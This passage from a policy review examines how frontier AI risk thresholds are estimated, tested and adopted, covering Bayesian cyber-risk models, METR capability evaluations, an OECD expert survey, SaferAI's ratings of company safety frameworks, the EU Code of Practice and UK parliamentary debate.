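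Broad bands are good enough when a risk is far from the limit. In the invented example, they could probably distinguish a model that adds 0.09 attacks a year from one that adds 0.001. They would be much less useful for the model that adds 0.009, because a small error in the estimate would put it above the limit of 0.01 and in the next band.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposed modeling cyberattacks with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. For instance, a model's autonomy might affect how many attacks one criminal can run. When an analyst enters new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the connected ones.

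In the earlier example, suppose analysts think that 10 and 100 attempts a year are equally likely. With the safeguards in place, the expected number of additional attacks is the average of 0.009 and 0.09, or about 0.05 a year. Then they receive an intelligence report that would be twice as likely if the true number of attempts were 100 rather than 10. The probability of 100 attempts rises from one half to two thirds, and the expected number of additional attacks rises to 0.063 a year. The network makes the remaining uncertainty explicit: there is now a one-in-three chance that the risk is within the limit. The rule is therefore incomplete until the regulator specifies whether the limit applies to the average or requires, for example, 95% confidence that the risk is within it.

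Jackson and colleagues used phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money, to illustrate how analysts could break a threat into measurable variables. They did not propose a definitive threshold. They warned that there is little or no data on some kinds of AI-enabled incident, that experts often disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. A network of such variables also becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps updating it.

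Jackson and Raman then helped run a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The resulting paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), found no consensus on the best method and several reasons to distrust the numbers existing methods produce.

Risk estimates can be too low because most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If both depend on the same skill, it can succeed up to 10% of the time, so the estimate can be too low by a factor of ten. Modelling the connections properly is laborious, since five variables have 10 pairs and ten variables have 45.

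Estimates also tend to be too low because analysts can cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen. The workshop paper suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, which are a poor basis for thresholds. This is a problem for using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues advise starting with a few key scenarios, but if the omitted scenarios matter, the resulting capability threshold will be too lenient. They had worried instead that companies would ignore likelihood and be too strict.

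No one can check the estimates against outcomes, either, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. The baseline is also getting harder to measure, as criminals start to use AI in ways that investigators can't see. Few experts know both AI and the relevant threat, so some researchers have used language models in their place. This is cheap, but somewhat circular when the aim is to judge how dangerous language models are.

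Researchers can check some estimates by running a randomised trial on a single step, such as how much better novice hackers do at a challenge with an AI model's help, and comparing the result with the figure in the risk model. Estimates can also be useful without being accurate. Two risk models may produce very different estimates of yearly damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour using several risk models side by side, and matching the strength of the evidence to the decision. So far this work supports the caution of the 2024 paper, because researchers have better ways to organise their judgements about AI risk but still can't show that the resulting numbers are close to the truth.

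### How certain are capability tests?

The preference for indirect use also depends on Koessler and colleagues' claim that the results of capability tests are "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. This was plausible in 2024 and still is for many tasks. For example, if a model identifies a possible flaw in a piece of software, testers can run the attack to see whether it works.

But the tests are becoming too easy for strong models. In January 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) said that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When a model passes nearly every task, the results give only a lower bound on its abilities. Estimates also depend on the version of the test. METR measures how long it takes for the length of the tasks that models can complete to double. When it moved to a new version of its test, its estimate for the period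 since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Tasks like these have no answer key, so the results depend on the marker's judgement. They measure research skill rather than the ability to build weapons, but that skill is relevant to the risk that AI development speeds up beyond human control.

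Deciding whether a threshold has been met can take considerable judgement, as a dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows. Under the company's safety framework, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and research automation plausibly explains the change. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it probably already had.

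Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, was relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators had deep access to Anthropic, but much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both they and the company's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

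This threshold describes AI's effect on a whole company, so checking it is more like estimating a risk than testing a model. The claim that capability tests are more certain than risk estimates is much stronger for narrow skills with checkable answers. Even for those skills, a company can't use a precise test result to determine whether its threshold should have been 0.2% or 0.11%, because that depends on the attackers. If the capability itself is open to interpretation, a company needs to decide in advance what it will do when its own experts disagree about the evidence.

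## How the paper was received and how far practice has followed it

A company or regulator that takes the paper's approach may have learned it elsewhere, since nuclear and aviation regulators had used risk limits for decades. The clearest evidence that the paper itself had an effect comes from the OECD, which ran a public consultation and an expert survey on AI thresholds in the second half of 2024.

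### Who has used the paper

The consultation opened on 26 July 2024, about five weeks after the paper appeared. One of its six questions was which publications people had found useful on AI risk thresholds. According to Schuett and colleagues, the 45 participants recommended 79 resources. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* came first with 11 mentions, followed by Koessler's paper with Lennart Heim on compute thresholds with eight. So people who followed the subject closely knew the work, although the participants chose to take part and the question nearly repeated the paper's title.

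The paper also shaped the survey. Schuett and colleagues cite it for their definition of a risk threshold. They asked experts about the four ways of choosing a limit that the paper describes from other industries, and tested its distinction between direct and indirect use. This influence isn't independent, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote the paper and led the survey.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw on the paper in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a long review of unresolved questions at each stage of managing AI risk. They use its figures from other industries and its criticism that capability thresholds capture only the possibility of harm and leave out the context in which people use a model. The review deliberately proposes no solutions, so the citation does not amount to an endorsement of the paper's main recommendation. Some of the paper's nuclear figures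 are out of date, so they should be checked before reuse.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems where experts lack a consensus, where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and where companies fail to do what everybody agrees on. Risk thresholds plausibly have all three kinds of problem. Researchers have no agreed way to estimate the risks, AI companies mostly set limits on capability whereas older industries would limit harm, and many of the limits companies set are vague.

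In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues called the literature on AI risk thresholds "nascent" and cited only two works besides the 2024 paper: the *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, and a report on risk tiers by Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, which came out of a workshop at Oxford. Some documents in the field also share authors. For example, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the assessment of company frameworks below. Agreement among these documents therefore provides less independent support than their number suggests.

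### What the experts thought

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take the survey, and 166 did so between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and only about 115 to 120 people answered the later ones.

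The experts liked the idea of risk thresholds. The statement that there should be risk thresholds scored 1.07, about the same as the one for capability thresholds (1.13) and far above the one for compute thresholds (0.28). The experts were less convinced by the paper's proposal for using risk thresholds.

| Statement | Mean score | Position in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 | Yes, as a secondary use |
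| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 | Yes, as the main use |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 | One possible duty |
| Companies should not treat a risk threshold as a strict rule for decisions | 0.00 | Agrees, while estimates are poor |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments eventually | −1.03 | Companies should start, but regulators have more legitimacy |
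| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 | Regulators are the most legitimate |

The experts supported direct use more strongly, as the first two scores show, which reverses the paper's order of preference. They did so even though they shared the authors' worry about unreliable estimates. The statement that a lack of reliable methods makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate scored 1.23.

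The wording may be part of the explanation. Saying that a limit should "inform" a decision commits nobody to much, whereas setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold is a specific procedure that a respondent can doubt. The experts were also evenly balanced on whether a risk threshold should be a strict rule, and they gave the highest score in the table to the mildest consequence, a closer look. These results are compatible with the paper's advice that risk estimates should count in a decision without settling it.

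Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of indirect use. On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, they averaged −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. The private-sector group had only about 25 people and may have included few from frontier AI companies, but the gap matters because the paper addresses its advice to companies first.

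Respondents gave almost equal support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) as ways to set the threshold. They were neutral about revealed preferences (−0.02). They also tended to agree (0.82) that limits from other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, might not apply to AI. The 2024 paper takes roughly the same position, treating those limits as guidance that may not transfer.

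Respondents favoured every part of the British scheme, with scores of 1.25 for an upper limit, 0.91 for a lower limit and 0.90 for the ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") in between. But a separate statement that there should be two tiers of risk threshold, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, scored only 0.02, and 9.3% chose "I don't know". Many respondents evidently liked each part of the scheme but were unsure how many tiers they wanted.

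The experts' strongest views were about who should set thresholds. The idea that companies alone should do so got the lowest score in the survey (−1.43), and letting them do so temporarily scored only slightly higher. The experts also tended to reject governments acting alone (−0.42). Yet a company that followed the paper's advice today would be setting its own limit, the arrangement these experts liked least. They particularly feared that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

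These results are suggestive at best. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues accept that this may have implied that they are. Some participants said they doubted that they were. In the consultation, which used open questions, 13 people discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### What companies have written down

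*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls thresholds an "essential element" of a safety framework. It describes them as marking the point at which a model's potential risks call for deeper inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards, so a company can set one without deciding how much harm it would accept.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI looked for that decision in twelve companies' frameworks and scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

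The criteria on risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept, resemble the paper's indirect use of risk thresholds. Under these criteria, a company should state a limit on harm and derive from it measurable signs of danger and measurable standards for its safeguards. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

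SaferAI's researchers agree with the paper that companies should state how much risk they accept. They add that a written limit makes it obvious when a company loosens its standards. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened later versions of their commitments without a clear justification.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This specifies one of the two parts of a risk threshold as the paper describes it, the severity of the harm (X), but not the other, the limit on added likelihood (Y). Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is a rate of technical progress, so it specifies neither. Google DeepMind's provision for comparing its models with its competitors' doesn't set an amount of risk either.

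There are three reasons to discount the SaferAI scores somewhat. The assessors measured companies against a model of risk management that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped propose. They scored what companies had promised in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promise. A company that deliberately chose capability thresholds, as the Seoul commitments allowed, was also bound to do badly on criteria about probability. Still, the low scores show that companies had adopted only half of the paper's advice, since they set capability thresholds without basing them on a stated amount of risk.

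It is also unclear whether a stated limit would have bound the companies. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and few had described anyone who could reject a convenient risk estimate.

California's frontier AI law may discourage companies from setting precise risk thresholds. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though SaferAI notes that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A promise to keep an added risk below 1% is easier for the state to enforce than a promise to keep risk "acceptable," so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the vaguer promise unless regulators also require a minimum of detail.

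### The European compromise

The EU does require more detail. Companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Two of its measures deal with risk thresholds, the subject of the 2024 paper.

Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimates don't have to be numerical. The company may write "moderate" or "critical", combine a verbal rating of likelihood with one of impact, or give ranges of percentages and of damage in euros.

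Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and to justify why its method works. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and it may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can currently do, so that there is always a further tier to watch for. The company may use other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable, and never for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

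The company must also include a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, improvements to the model after the tests and people getting round the safeguards. In the earlier example of attacks on infrastructure, a company worried that its testers had missed something might act when a model raised attackers' success rate to 0.15%, rather than 0.2%. That would cover a modest error in the tests. It would not be enough if the company had underestimated the number of attempts tenfold, because the right threshold would then be 0.11%.

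This is close to the structure that Koessler and colleagues recommended, in which decisions rest mainly on a model's capabilities and estimates of harm play a supporting role. But the risk threshold itself is missing, since a company can follow both measures without stating a maximum probability of harm, although it must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks it accepts are acceptable. A numerical limit would be most useful in that explanation, and a demanding regulator could press for one.

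Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the paper's ideas could easily have reached it through him. They could also have come from elsewhere, because capability-based tiers were already common in company frameworks by then, and risk estimates and safety margins are standard in other industries.

The Code also departs from the authors' view of who should choose the acceptance criteria, because companies choose them and the regulator only reviews them. In the OECD survey, experts were almost exactly neutral (−0.03) on a statement describing a very similar arrangement, in which governments set outer bounds and general guidance and companies set the individual thresholds.

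### Britain's missing thresholds

British MPs have come closer to the paper's position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee holds that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry.

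A risk threshold alone would achieve little in Britain, partly because of the other gaps the committee identified. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation, which doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company assess a model differently. If ministers announced a threshold, they would still have no right to see the models, check the risk estimates or stop a release. The committee therefore proposes combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. Such a duty could operate without a fixed limit, much as ALARP does, but a court or regulator would still have to decide how much prevention is enough.

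The government has so far taken up other parts of the report. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI safety: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed them as an echo of its report and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). None of the principles is a limit on risk, though independent verification depends on something like one. Independent experts are to check whether developers manage risks "effectively", and without an agreed standard they will have to supply their own.

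Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The warning doesn't include a probability, and the government hasn't stated a level of risk to compare it with. The government may be better placed to start with cyberattacks. Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect better detection or more willingness to report, but counts like these could help to estimate the number of attempted attacks, which companies can't observe themselves.
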